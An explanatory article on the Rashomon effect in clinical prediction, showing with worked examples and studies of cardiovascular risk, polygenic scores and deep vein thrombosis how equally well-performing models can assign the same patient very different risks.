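# The Rashomon effect in clinical prediction: validating and choosing among many near-optimal models

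## What it means for several clinical models to fit equally well

A clinical prediction model is a rule, equation or algorithm that turns a patient's data into an estimated probability of a diagnosis or future outcome. General practitioners in the UK use QRISK3 to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and to advise on statins. CRASH estimates the risk of death after a traumatic brain injury. Researchers publish thousands of these models every year. Most give one number per patient and no indication of how uncertain it is. Riley's *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* argues that models should also report this uncertainty.

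In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman gave the name "Rashomon effect" to the fact that many different models often predict the same outcome from the same data about equally well. In medicine, the effect is one reason for uncertainty about individual patients, because two equally good models may assign the same patient quite different risks.

### How researchers judge a prediction model

Calling clinical models "equally good" is meaningless without specifying a performance measure. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) compares 32 such measures. Its running example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. The paper applies ADNEX to 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

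The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Many medical papers report the C statistic, which equals the AUC for yes-or-no outcomes. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave it at 0.91, but no woman would then reach the level of risk at which surgeons operate more extensively.

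Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the observed frequency of the outcome. The 894 women had 23% more malignant tumours than ADNEX predicted, so its risks were on average too low. A stricter standard, which Van Calster and colleagues call moderate calibration, requires agreement at each level of predicted risk. For example, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the outcome. Strong calibration would require the same agreement for every combination of predictor values, which they consider unattainable in practice. The Rashomon effect can therefore persist, because two moderately calibrated models can still give the same patient different risks. Each model's calibration is averaged over a different group of patients.

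The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Lower scores are better, and both ranking and calibration affect them. The scale depends on how common the outcome is. A model that gives every patient the average risk *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when half the patients have the outcome and 0.09 when a tenth do.

None of these measures takes account of what a doctor does with the risk. For that, researchers need a decision threshold, the predicted risk above which a clinician would test or treat. The usual threshold for ADNEX is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Net benefit builds this exchange rate into a score:

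net benefit = (true positives − false positives × *t* / (1 − *t*)) / number of patients

Here *t* is the decision threshold. At 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 women with malignant tumours and 164 with benign ones, so its net benefit was (414 − 164/9) / 894, or 0.44. Operating extensively on all 894 women would have given 0.43, so the model's advantage at this threshold was small.

All these figures also depend on whose data went into them, so two models that perform equally well in one population may not in another. Internal validation estimates performance in the population the model came from, for instance by cross-validation (holding back each part of the data in turn) or by bootstrapping (redrawing patients at random, with replacement). External validation applies the finished model, unchanged, to patients from another place or time. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley,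 Archer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates external validation with a model for the recurrence of breast cancer within five years, built on 1,546 patients from Rotterdam and tested on 686 from a German study. The German patients had 27% more recurrences than the model predicted.

### Breiman's observation

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, took the name "Rashomon effect" from the Japanese film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell very different stories. His first example is a linear regression in which a researcher has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 possible combinations, and generally many of them come within 1% of the lowest error but differ in which variables look important.

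Breiman found the same thing with decision trees and neural networks, which were newer methods at the time. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. When he removed a random 2–3% of a data set and grew the tree again, the new tree could look quite different from the old one and have almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, each time from new random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

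Breiman worried mainly about explanation, because if many equations fit equally well, none of them can show which variables drive the outcome. He complained that medical journals had settled on logistic regression as the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes and the Cox model for survival times, without asking whether another survival model that fitted equally well would lead to different conclusions.

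Models with conflicting explanations can still make similar predictions. In *Machine Learning and Radiogenomics*, Kang, Rancati and colleagues (2018) describe five gene expression models for breast cancer, four of which agreed significantly on patients' prognosis despite having very different inputs. Researchers have to measure in each case whether equally good models disagree about patients.

### Two signs and 200 patients

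Two models can tie on every measure and still make conflicting predictions. In an invented example of 200 patients, 50 have both clinical signs A and B, 50 have only A, 50 have only B, and 50 have neither. Model A uses only sign A, and model B uses only sign B.

| Group (50 patients each) | Events | Observed risk | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sign | 2 | 4% | 12% | 12% |
| A only | 10 | 20% | 40% | 12% |
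| B only | 10 | 20% | 12% | 40% |
| Both signs | 30 | 60% | 40% | 40% |

Model A predicts each patient's risk as the event rate among patients with the same sign A status, which is 40% for the 100 patients with the sign and 12% for the 100 without it. Model B does the same with sign B. Both models are calibrated in the moderate sense and have an AUC of 0.68 and a Brier score of 0.173.

Suppose clinicians treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds 25%. With model A they treat the 100 patients who have sign A, and with model B the 100 who have sign B. Net benefit is 0.10 with either model. But for each of the 100 patients who have exactly one sign, one model predicts a 40% risk and the other 12%. The observed risk in this group is 20%, which neither model predicts for any patient.

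The two models lead to different treatment decisions only if the treatment threshold is between 12% and 40%. At a threshold of 10%, clinicians would treat everyone under either model, and at 50% they would treat no one.

### The Rashomon set

The Rashomon set makes "about equally well" precise. It contains all models *f* of a given kind whose performance lies within a stated tolerance, ε, of a reference model:

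{ *f* : loss(*f*) ≤ loss(reference) + ε }

The loss is any error measure where lower is better, such as the Brier score or 1 − AUC. The reference model is usually the best performer found, but *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) allows any model with satisfactory performance, which would suit a hospital that already uses one. The survey *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) lists "ε-level set" and "set of good models" as other names for the same set.

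Which models count as near-optimal depends on the loss. Dividing all of model A's predicted risks by 100 leaves its AUC unchanged, so the shrunken model belongs in the set with the original if the loss is 1 − AUC. If the loss is the Brier score, the shrunken model drops out at any sensible tolerance, because its score is 0.26 instead of 0.173. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2023) reports a similar dependence in real data. Among three data sets plotted side by side, predictions varied most for sleep apnoea across models with near-optimal training loss, but most for breast cancer across models with near-optimal AUC.

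*Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models* (Vereijken, Reps and colleagues, 2026) used Dutch general practice records to predict dementia, lung cancer and colorectal cancer with four algorithms. The study used fifteen different measures to choose each algorithm's settings, such as the maximum depth of a tree, which produced 180 models. Its summary says that the models performed similarly across the population, but that the choice of measure significantly affected individual patients' predicted risk. The claim of similar performance does not fit AdaBoost well, because the three AdaBoost models with the best AUC were also the worst calibrated, and the rest had an AUC at least 10% lower. The models with the best AUC were often not the ones tuned on AUC.

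Which models belong to the Rashomon set also depends on the tolerance and the family of models. In the two-sign example, a model that uses both signs and predicts the observed risk of each of the four groups has a Brier score of 0.150. If the family includes this model and it is the reference, models A and B belong to the set only when the tolerance is at least about 0.023. If the family allows only one sign per model, A and B both belong to the set even at a tolerance of zero.

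No general rule determines ε. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, advise making it large enough that the set probably includes the model that will perform best in use, because a model that performs slightly worse on the training data may well perform better later. They suggest computing a confidence interval for performance on new cases, for example, or using formal statistical tests. Published practice is looser. *Machine learning based multimodel prediction of poor wellbeing*, a study of adults in Indian urban informal settlements, defines its Rashomon set as the top three tree-based models by AUC, however far apart their AUCs are.

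How the models compare also depends on the data. Suppose a second sample of 200 patients has the same four groups and again 52 events, but 14 events occur among the patients with only sign A and 6 among those with only sign B. Applied unchanged to this sample, model A has a Brier score of 0.162 and model B has a score of 0.184. This difference results from just four events falling in a different group, yet it is almost as large as the one that separated both models from the model with two signs.

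### Measuring the conflict

Predictive multiplicity occurs when models in one Rashomon set give conflicting predictions for the same person. Marx and colleagues introduced two measures of it for yes-or-no predictions. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one model in the set gives a different prediction from the reference model. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if one other model in the set replaced the reference model.

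Ambiguity and discrepancy are both 50% when the set contains only models A and B and the threshold is 25%. The two measures can differ when the set has more models. Marx and colleagues construct 100 cases and four equally accurate classifiers, each of which misclassifies a different 25 cases. Any two classifiers disagree on 50 cases, so discrepancy is 50%. But every case receives conflicting predictions from at least one pair, so ambiguity is 100%.

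Accuracy limits discrepancy because two yes-or-no classifiers can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong. The share of disagreements therefore cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, which is at most 2*r* + ε for a reference model with error rate *r* and a tolerance of ε. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, a reference that errs on 5% of patients can conflict with any one competitor on at most 11% of them. If the reference errs on a third of patients, that limit rises to about two-thirds.

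Marx and colleagues applied the measures to eight data sets on arrest and failure to appear in court. In one, covering 5,380 people, the reference model had an error rate of 32.7%. At a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Across all eight data sets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%, so it can't safely be assumed to be low or high without measuring it.

Clinical models usually output probabilities, and two models can place a person on the same side of a threshold while giving very different risks. Watson-Daniels and colleagues show two models that make identical yes-or-no predictions but give one person risks of 9.3% and 40.0%. They therefore add a second quantity, δ, the smallest change in risk that counts as a conflict. Ambiguity becomes the share of people whose risk changes by at least δ under at least one model in the set, and discrepancy becomes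 the largest share whose risk changes by that much under any single model. For each person they also compute a viable prediction range, from the lowest to the highest risk that any model in the set assigns.

With a tolerance of 1% and δ at 20 percentage points, ambiguity was 35.3% in a breast cancer data set and 95.8% in one on sleep apnoea, while discrepancy was only 3.6% and 1.2%. In the sleep apnoea data, nearly everyone's risk would shift by at least 20 points under some near-optimal model. Ambiguity describes what is possible for each person, because the method searches separately for a near-optimal model that raises or lowers that person's risk. On those data, a hospital that replaced its model with any single near-optimal alternative would see a shift that large in at most about one person in eighty.

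Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a conflict ratio for each person. It is the share of models whose prediction for that person is in the minority, from 0 when all models agree to 0.5 when they split evenly. Unlike ambiguity, the ratio distinguishes a case where one model in a thousand disagrees from one where the models are substantially divided. However, it depends on which models are in the pool.

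### Ways to obtain a set

Researchers can list every model in the Rashomon set only for simple families such as small decision trees. For linear classifiers, Marx and colleagues used integer programming, a form of exhaustive search, to find the most conflicting members of the set without listing the others. For neural networks, exact computation is generally intractable, according to *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026). Researchers instead build an empirical Rashomon set by training a pool of models and keeping those within the tolerance of the best one in the pool.

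A pool of models that fit equally well can come from applying different algorithms, such as logistic regression and a neural network, to the same patients. Differences between the predictions then reflect the developer's choice of method. The pool can also come from applying one algorithm to resampled patients, in which case the differences reflect chance in which patients entered the study. This kind of variation in a patient's predicted risk is called instability. Or the developer can keep both the algorithm and the patients fixed and change only the random seed, the number that determines a computer's random choices, such as the starting weights of a neural network. There is no medical or statistical reason to prefer one seed over another.

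Frohnapfel and colleagues tested how much the source of variety among models matters. They generated artificial data in which the two outcomes overlapped completely for half the test cases, so a good set of models should split evenly on those cases. They trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 cases, varying only the seed and the trees' settings. These trees made similar predictions even in the region of overlap, so the conflict ratios were far too low. A set of 200 trees, each trained on 800 resampled cases, came close to the correct ratios. The difference may be smaller in other settings, because the tolerance was generous, at ten percentage points of accuracy, and decision trees are unusually sensitive to their data. An analysis of employment data from the American Community Survey, also with decision trees, gave similar results.

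A pool of models chosen for convenience can miss most of the conflicting predictions. Marx and colleagues repeated their analysis of the same 5,380 people, with the same tolerance, using 1,100 logistic regressions that differed only in how strongly they penalised large coefficients. Measured ambiguity fell from 44% to 10% and discrepancy from 17% to 7%. Finding no conflicts in a pool is therefore only weak evidence that none exist.

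### What a conflict can reveal

In the two-sign example, the models conflict because each leaves out a sign that the other uses. A model with both signs assigns a risk of 4% to patients with neither sign, 20% to those with one and 60% to those with both. Its AUC is 0.77, compared with 0.68 for each single-sign model, and its Brier score is 0.150, compared with 0.173. At the 25% threshold, clinicians would treat only the 50 patients with both signs, and net benefit would rise from 0.10 to 0.117. The 100 patients on whom the two models disagreed all fall below the threshold. A developer who had noticed the disagreement and asked what set those patients apart could have found the better model.

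In this example, models can also agree on a prediction that is inaccurate. Models A and B both predict a 40% risk for patients with both signs, but 60% of those patients have the event. Both predict 12% for patients with neither sign, whose observed risk is 4%. Among treated patients, the largest error is 20 percentage points, whether the models agree or conflict.

Models that fit equally well may also use different variables that carry the same information. Breiman reanalysed data on 155 hepatitis patients with 19 variables, from which earlier researchers had picked four as important. When the statisticians Diaconis and Efron resampled the patients 500 times and repeated the selection, none of the four appeared in more than 60% of the samples. Breiman traced the confusion to two highly correlated variables, numbers 12 and 17. A random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote)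 had a test error of 14.3% with either variable alone and did no better with both, so each could stand in for the other. A developer can tell whether two variables are interchangeable in this way or add to each other by fitting a model with both and testing it on other patients.

Even that test can be hard to interpret. Li (2025), in *Identify the underlying true model from other models for clinical practice*, simulated 728,000 data sets in which two predictors generated the outcome, and compared the true model with other models on 25 performance measures. The true model had an average AUC of 0.81. Models that used only one of the two predictors had an AUC that was lower by 0.04 or 0.14 on average, depending on which predictor they kept, and in some scenarios the difference was close to zero. Adding an irrelevant variable to the true model left the AUC unchanged to two decimal places. A model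 can therefore perform almost as well as the true model on the usual measures even if it lacks a real cause of the outcome or contains a useless variable.

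## Cardiovascular risk in England: nineteen techniques for the same patients

In 2020, England's national guidance recommended considering statins, which lower cholesterol, for anyone whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was 10% or more (*The consistency of machine learning and statistical models in predicting clinical risks*, The BMJ, 2020). A patient near that threshold might get a different recommendation if the GP surgery's software used a model other than QRISK3. *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) tested how often this could happen by applying nineteen prediction techniques to the same patients.

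Their data came from the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a database of general practice records that covers about 7% of England's population and is linked to hospital and death records. The study included 3.66 million patients aged 25 to 84 from 391 practices, with records from 1998 to 2018. The researchers picked a random date in each patient's record as the starting point. None of the patients had a history of cardiovascular disease or a statin prescription at that point. The models predicted whether a patient would develop coronary heart disease or have an ischaemic stroke or a transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke") within the next ten years.

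Six of the nineteen techniques were survival models, which predict the time until an event. Three of these were Cox models: QRISK3, the older Framingham score from the United States, and a new model fitted to the English data. The other three each assumed a specific form for the distribution of survival times. The remaining thirteen techniques were a conventional logistic regression and twelve families of machine learning models.

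The twelve families contained fewer than twelve algorithms because logistic regression, random forests and neural networks each appeared three times, once from each of three software packages. Li and colleagues counted these separately because the packages offer different settings, and a developer who prefers one package may get a different "best" model. For each family they drew 100 samples of patients and searched for the settings that gave the highest C statistic, producing 1,200 machine learning models. They then tested all the models on the quarter of patients they had held back.

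Every model except Framingham used the predictors in QRISK3, such as age, sex, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol, ethnicity, local deprivation, and certain diseases and medicines. Many values were missing, including the cholesterol ratio for 65% of patients and ethnicity for 54%. The researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates ten times and averaged the resulting predictions.

### Similar scores, different risks

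All the models had C statistics of about 0.87 and Brier scores of about 0.03. Li and colleagues treated their performance as comparable, without setting a numerical tolerance. They then looked at patients whose QRISK3 risk was about 10%, the decision threshold for statins.

| Model | Predicted ten-year risk for the same group |
|---|---|
| QRISK3 | 9.5–10.5% |
| Random forest (Sklearn package) | 3.1–9.3% |
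| Random forest (Caret package) | 2.9–9.2% |
| Neural network (Caret package) | 2.4–7.2% |
| Logistic regression (Caret package) | 2.2–5.8% |

The study also counted how many patients would cross a 7.5% risk threshold if the model changed. QRISK3 put 223,815 test patients above the threshold, and 57.8% of them (about 129,000) would fall below it with another model. Of the 691,664 patients at or below the threshold, 13.6% (about 94,000) would rise above it. The threshold is lower than the 10% in the English guidance, but reclassification was also high at a different threshold and with a different reference model.

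The models disagreed most about patients with high predicted risks, while most models gave similar predictions for patients at low risk. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because a model that halves every risk lowers a 1% risk by half a percentage point and a 20% risk by ten percentage points.

Much of the models' C statistic of 0.87 probably comes from age, because the study included adults from 25 to 84, and almost any model will rank a typical 75-year-old above a typical 30-year-old. In *Benchmarking survival machine learning models for 10-year cardiovascular disease risk prediction* (Liu, Krentz and colleagues, 2026), QRISK3 had a much lower AUC, 0.735, among English patients aged 40 and over. Liu and colleagues attribute their lower figure to a stricter ten-year match between predictors and outcomes, so age range may be only part of the reason. Still, when one predictor largely determines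 the ranking, models can have the same C statistic but use the other predictors differently.

### Patients who leave before ten years

The neural network's predictions differed from QRISK3's almost entirely in one direction, ranging for 95% of patients from 23.2 percentage points lower to 0.1 points higher. If the models merely weighed the predictors differently, the neural network should give some patients higher risks than QRISK3 does and others lower.

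In *Do AI disease prediction models underestimate risk?*, Tjeerd van Staa, one of the researchers, told Healey that the team was "very surprised" by the results, then realised the reason was that most of the machine learning models ignored censoring. A patient's record is censored when observation stops before the event or the end of the prediction period, for instance because the patient moves to another practice. No one then knows whether the patient later had a heart attack. These models treated such patients as if they had stayed healthy for the full ten years. In the University of Manchester's *‘Revolutionary’ algorithms underestimate risk to patients* (2020), van Staa gives the example of someone registered for a few months, whose record the algorithms would count as ten years of data.

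An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose 1,000 patients have a true ten-year risk of 10%, and 50 of them have an event in the first five years. Half of the other 950 then leave the practice. Of the 475 who stay, 25 have an event in the next five years. The records therefore show 75 events, and the estimated risk depends on how the analyst handles the 475 patients who left.

| Treatment of the 475 patients who left | Calculation | Estimated ten-year risk |
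|---|---|---|
| Count them as event-free for ten years | 75 / 1,000 | 7.5% |
| Remove them from the data | 75 / 525 | 14.3% |
| Count them only while under observation | 1 − (950/1,000 × 450/475) | 10% |

Survival models take the approach in the last row. They estimate the risk in each period from the patients still under observation, then multiply the chances of getting through each period without an event. This gives the right answer if patients who leave would have had the same later risk as similar patients who stay.

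In the BMJ study, about 88% of the records were censored. When Li and colleagues removed everyone whose record stopped before ten years without an event, only 0.45 million of the 3.66 million patients remained. Some people moved away or died of other causes. Starting dates were also random, and a patient who started in 2009 or later could not have ten years of follow-up by the end of 2018.

Short follow-up alone does not make a ten-year model unusable. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison* (Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues, 2026) reports that QRISK3's developers had a median follow-up of 4.4 years. But the developers used a Cox model, which counts each patient only for the time observed.

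Li and colleagues checked calibration against observed risks that accounted for censoring. The models that ignored censoring predicted risks that were clearly too low. The nineteen techniques were therefore not equally well calibrated by this measure, although Li and colleagues describe their calibration as similar in the paper's summary.

### How a Brier score of 0.03 can hide the error

The description of similar calibration is based on the Brier scores, which were all about 0.03. Those scores could hardly have differed much, because events were rare. If 3% of people have the event, even a model that predicts zero risk for everyone scores 0.03.

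Suppose 10,000 patients include 8,000 with a true risk of 1% and 2,000 with a true risk of 11%. About 300 of them will have an event, 220 of them in the high-risk group. A model that predicts each patient's true risk has an expected Brier score of 0.0275. A second model that halves every risk scores 0.0281. Both scores round to 0.03, and both models have the same AUC. With a treatment threshold of 10%, the first model selects all 2,000 high-risk patients and the second selects none.

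The two scores are so close because most of the Brier score comes from chance, which no model can remove. For a patient with a true risk *p* and a predicted risk *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The model affects only the second term. For a high-risk patient in the example, the first term is 0.098, and halving the prediction from 11% to 5.5% adds 0.003. Averaging over the population makes this difference even smaller, because most patients are at low risk.

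A Brier score that counts censored patients as event-free can also give a better result to a model that makes the same error. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the records show 75 events. Against those records, predicting 7.5% for everyone scores 0.0694, slightly better than the 0.0700 for the correct prediction of 10%.

In Liu and colleagues' more recent data, the score barely distinguished the models from a constant prediction. They compared seven survival models, including a random survival forest and two neural networks, each with two sets of predictors. About 6% of the women in their development data had a cardiovascular event, so predicting 6% for every woman would score about 0.056. The fourteen results for women ranged from 0.055 to 0.059. For men, a constant prediction would score 0.090, and the models scored between 0.088 and 0.098. Yet all the models ranked patients far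 better than chance, with AUCs from 0.72 to 0.78.

The paper interprets QRISK3's lower Brier score in women, 0.069 against 0.104 in men, as a sign of better calibration. Most of this gap would appear even with constant predictions, because fewer women had events. Calibration curves would be more informative, as would comparing each score with that of a constant prediction.

### What censoring does not explain

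Censoring explains why most of the machine learning predictions were lower than QRISK3's, but how much of the remaining variation it explains is less clear. For patients with a QRISK3 risk of about 10%, one random forest predicted risks from 2.9% to 9.2%, whereas a uniform reduction would have lowered all their predictions by the same amount.

A model that counts leavers as event-free will underestimate risk more for younger patients, because they are more likely to leave their practices. When Li and colleagues excluded censored records, the remaining patients were older on average for the same reason. If a young smoker and an older person with few risk factors both have a true risk of 10%, the smoker will get the lower prediction. This could account for some of the spread in the table of predictions.

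The researchers tried to isolate the effect of censoring by repeating the analysis without the censored patients. The size of the predicted risks changed, but their variability did not. They concluded that censoring alone did not explain the inconsistency. The result supports that conclusion, but removing censored patients is an imperfect test. As the invented example shows, it replaces an underestimate (7.5%) with an overestimate (14.3%), and the overestimate is again larger in groups where more people leave. It also discards 88% of the data.

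Comparisons between models that make the same mistake are more convincing. Li and colleagues found that the same algorithm gave individual patients different risks when it came from different software packages. Those models used the same predictors and treated censored patients the same way, so censoring cannot be the main reason for the differences. The group's ranges for the two random forests in the table are nearly identical, at 2.9–9.2% and 3.1–9.3%, but an individual patient could still fall at different points in them. Some of the variation within a family may also be due to instability, because each of its 100 models was trained on a different sample of patients.

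Counting patients who left as event-free can only lower a prediction, so it cannot explain why about 94,000 people with a QRISK3 risk of 7.5% or less would exceed that threshold with another model. Other differences between the models, such as Framingham's American data and different predictors, must be responsible. The inconsistencies also persisted when the researchers built models with data from one part of England and tested them on data from another, and when they changed the number of predictors.

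A developer who required good calibration would exclude the logistic and machine learning models from the Rashomon set and keep at most the six survival models. Li and colleagues recommend survival models that clinicians can explain, such as QRISK3. Their evidence strongly supports accounting for censoring, but it gives less reason to prefer QRISK3 to another survival model, because the most striking figures all compare QRISK3 with models that ignored censoring. Researchers have separately examined how much well-calibrated models disagree, using patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis.

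In 2020, the team left out random survival forests because the available software could not handle so many patients. Six years later, Liu and colleagues included one in a study of 849,651 records from 469,496 patients in England. With the QRISK3 predictors, the forest had the highest AUC for women in the main test data, 0.771, compared with about 0.758 for two versions of the Cox model. In London practices that the researchers had held back, the forest's AUC was lower than the Cox models', at 0.730 compared with 0.766. Of the later studies, this one comes closest to repeating the BMJ comparison with survival methods throughout. But its description of the follow-up is unclear, since it mentions both checking that patients had an eligible ten-year period and keeping people with shorter follow-up. Its results also cover only average performance, so they do not show whether the models gave the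 same patient the same risk.

### Choosing among published models

Most clinicians and hospitals choose a model that someone else has built. Kastrati and colleagues compared QRISK3, the European SCORE2 and the American PREVENT, all of which major guidelines recommend. In 302,670 eligible participants in UK Biobank, a British health study, the models' AUCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.75 in women and from 0.68 to 0.69 in men. The researchers described the models' performance as similar.

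These models predict different outcomes. PREVENT includes heart failure, for example, while QRISK3 includes transient ischaemic attacks. During follow-up, 8.5% of men had an event by QRISK3's definition, 4.2% by PREVENT's and 3.7% by SCORE2's. A man could therefore get a risk of 8% from one model and 4% from another without either being wrong. A hospital would need to check that the models share an outcome before treating such a difference as predictive multiplicity.

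Polygenic risk scores allow a comparison with a common outcome and no censoring. A polygenic risk score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate a person's inherited susceptibility to a disease. Clinics and companies already offer such scores for coronary heart disease. *Evaluating Performance and Agreement of Coronary Heart Disease Polygenic Risk Scores* (Abramowitz, Boulier and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 of them in 171,095 participants in All of Us, a US research programme. Of these participants, 59% were genetically most similar to a European reference population and 21% to an African one. The researchers tested how well the scores identified the 17,589 people who already had coronary heart disease, so there was no follow-up from which participants could be lost.

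Abramowitz and colleagues counted scores as practically equivalent if models containing them differed by no more than 0.02 in both AUC and Brier score, and 46 of the 48 qualified. Agreement about individuals was poor. The intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 when all scores rank a person identically and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance, was 0.373. The scores also differed in whom they classed as high risk. Light's kappa, which measures agreement on categories beyond chance, never exceeded 0.56.

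One in five participants had at least one score that put them in the top 5% of risk and another that put them in the bottom 5%. This figure is high partly because there were 46 scores, and each was another chance of an extreme result. If the scores were independent, about 82% of people would have been in both the top and bottom 5%. The observed 20% means that the scores share a good deal of information, but not enough to be interchangeable.

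The tolerance was also generous. Because 10.3% of participants were affected, predicting a 10.3% risk for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.092, which is within the tolerance unless the best model scored below 0.072. The models included age and sex as well as the genetic score, which also made ties in AUC more likely. Scores in the smaller groups that tied within narrower margins agreed better, but still not completely.

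The researchers repeated the analysis in 41,193 participants in the Penn Medicine BioBank and 53,092 in ATLAS, a biobank at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each biobank, a different set of scores performed equally well, and those scores again agreed poorly about individuals. A hospital therefore can't assume that scores that perform equally well elsewhere will do so among its own patients. In Britain, Clifton, Collister and colleagues (2022) had earlier compared pairs of scores for breast cancer, hypertension and dementia in *Assessing agreement between different polygenic risk scores in the UK Biobank*. The two scores in each pair had almost the same AUC, although at least 20% of the variants in the older score had no close equivalent in the newer one.

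Percentiles can overstate the disagreement in absolute risk. If the average risk is 10% and each standard deviation of a score multiplies the odds of disease by 1.4, moving from the 5th to the 95th percentile raises a person's risk from about 6% to 16%. That change is still easily enough to cross a treatment threshold. Penn Medicine's *Study highlights inconsistencies of genetic markers for predicting heart disease* (2024) reports that the researchers advise using the scores together with clinical and lifestyle factors.

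*Advancing Clinical Implementation of Cardiovascular Polygenic Risk Scores Through Patient-Level Robustness Assessment*, a 2026 preprint, compared polygenic scores in 4,137 people from the CoLaus|PsyCoLaus cohort. All were free of cardiovascular disease at the start, and 478 had an event over a median of 14.4 years. Sixteen scores performed equivalently, but a typical person's result varied by 18 percentile points in either direction depending on the score used. The researchers then added each score to SCORE2-OP, the version of SCORE2 for older people. The resulting models disagreed about the risk category of 75.6% of participants, and 54.6% were at low risk according to one model and at high risk according to another. Changes of category were concentrated near the guideline thresholds and were far more common than those caused by errors in measuring blood pressure.

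The preprint also examined whether the conflicts contained useful information, as they did in the two-sign example. People with conflicting polygenic scores had no distinct clinical profile, and the scores disagreed about as much as they would by chance if all sixteen measured the same inherited risk with different errors. Almost all the predictive power came from what the scores had in common.

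## Suspected deep vein thrombosis: five techniques and one decision threshold

Most of the machine learning models in the English cardiovascular study mishandled patients who left before the ten years were up. Diagnostic models avoid this problem because they estimate whether the patient has the disease now. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) compared five techniques for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot, usually in the leg, that can be fatal if it travels to the lungs.

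The data came from eight earlier studies with a total of 6,087 patients who had leg symptoms. Ultrasound found a clot in 1,146 of them (19%). Every model used the same six predictors: age, sex, a previous clot, active cancer, the result of a D-dimer test (a blood test for fragments of dissolving clots), and whether another diagnosis was at least as likely.

An ordinary logistic regression, a ridge logistic regression (which penalises large coefficients) and a small neural network each had an AUC of 0.84. A support vector machine, which is fitted to maximise the gap between patients with and without the disease, had an AUC of 0.82, and a random forest had 0.81. Yusufujiang and colleagues describe all five as similar without setting a tolerance. A tolerance of 0.01 in AUC would admit only the first three to the Rashomon set, and admitting all five would require a tolerance of 0.03.

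### Similar ranking, different risks

Much of the ranking comes from one predictor, the D-dimer test. It was positive in 91% of patients with a clot and 39% of the others, so a rule based on this test alone would have an AUC of 0.76. Any technique that ranks patients with a positive test above those with a negative one therefore gets most of the way from 0.5, the AUC of chance, to 0.84. But the AUC depends only on how patients are ranked, so techniques with similar AUCs can still give the same patient very different risks.

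The paper shows the predictions for ten randomly chosen patients. For patient 195, they ranged from 0% to 10%. Patients with a predicted risk above the decision threshold of 2% would normally have an ultrasound scan. That threshold implies that up to 49 unnecessary scans are acceptable for each clot found.

| Technique | AUC | Risk for patient 195 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
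| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.84 | 1.1% | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.173 |
| Ridge logistic regression | 0.84 | 2.8% | 1 | 0 | 0.172 |
| Neural network | 0.84 | 1.2% | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.150 |
| Support vector machine | 0.82 | 10% | 1 | 0 | 0.172 |
| Random forest | 0.81 | 0% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.149 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a clot whose predicted risk reaches the threshold, and specificity is the share of patients without a clot whose risk stays below it. The net benefits can be calculated from these two published figures and the number of patients with a clot.

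Patient 195 would have a scan with ridge regression but not with ordinary regression or the neural network. A much larger difference in estimated risk can leave the decision unchanged. Patient 1142's estimated risk was 36% with ordinary regression, 37% with the neural network and 3% with the random forest, all above the 2% threshold.

### How much is due to poor calibration

The random forest and the support vector machine were clearly miscalibrated. The forest's "risk" is the share of its 1,000 trees that predict a clot. If a clot is unlikely but still a real possibility, nearly every tree may predict no clot, which puts that share close to zero. A support vector machine does not produce probabilities, so the software fits a second regression to convert its output into risks. Yusufujiang and colleagues included both models to show how much calibration can vary between models with similar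 AUCs, and do not recommend either for clinical use.

With ridge logistic regression, no patient's risk fell below the 2% threshold, so every patient would have a scan. Ordinary logistic regression put about 1,550 patients, a quarter of the total, below it. This difference is harder to dismiss, because the study reports good calibration for ordinary regression and only a slight underestimation of higher risks for ridge regression.

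This happens because the penalty in ridge regression pulls predictions towards the average, which barely changes their order. At the average risk of 19%, the odds of a clot are about 0.23. Ordinary regression puts patient 195's odds about 21 times lower than that, and ridge regression only about eight times lower.

Developers use the penalty to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in a small sample, but this sample was large. Yusufujiang and colleagues calculated that 266 patients would have been enough for a logistic regression with six predictors. A well-chosen penalty would therefore have been close to zero, and the two regressions would have given nearly the same risks.

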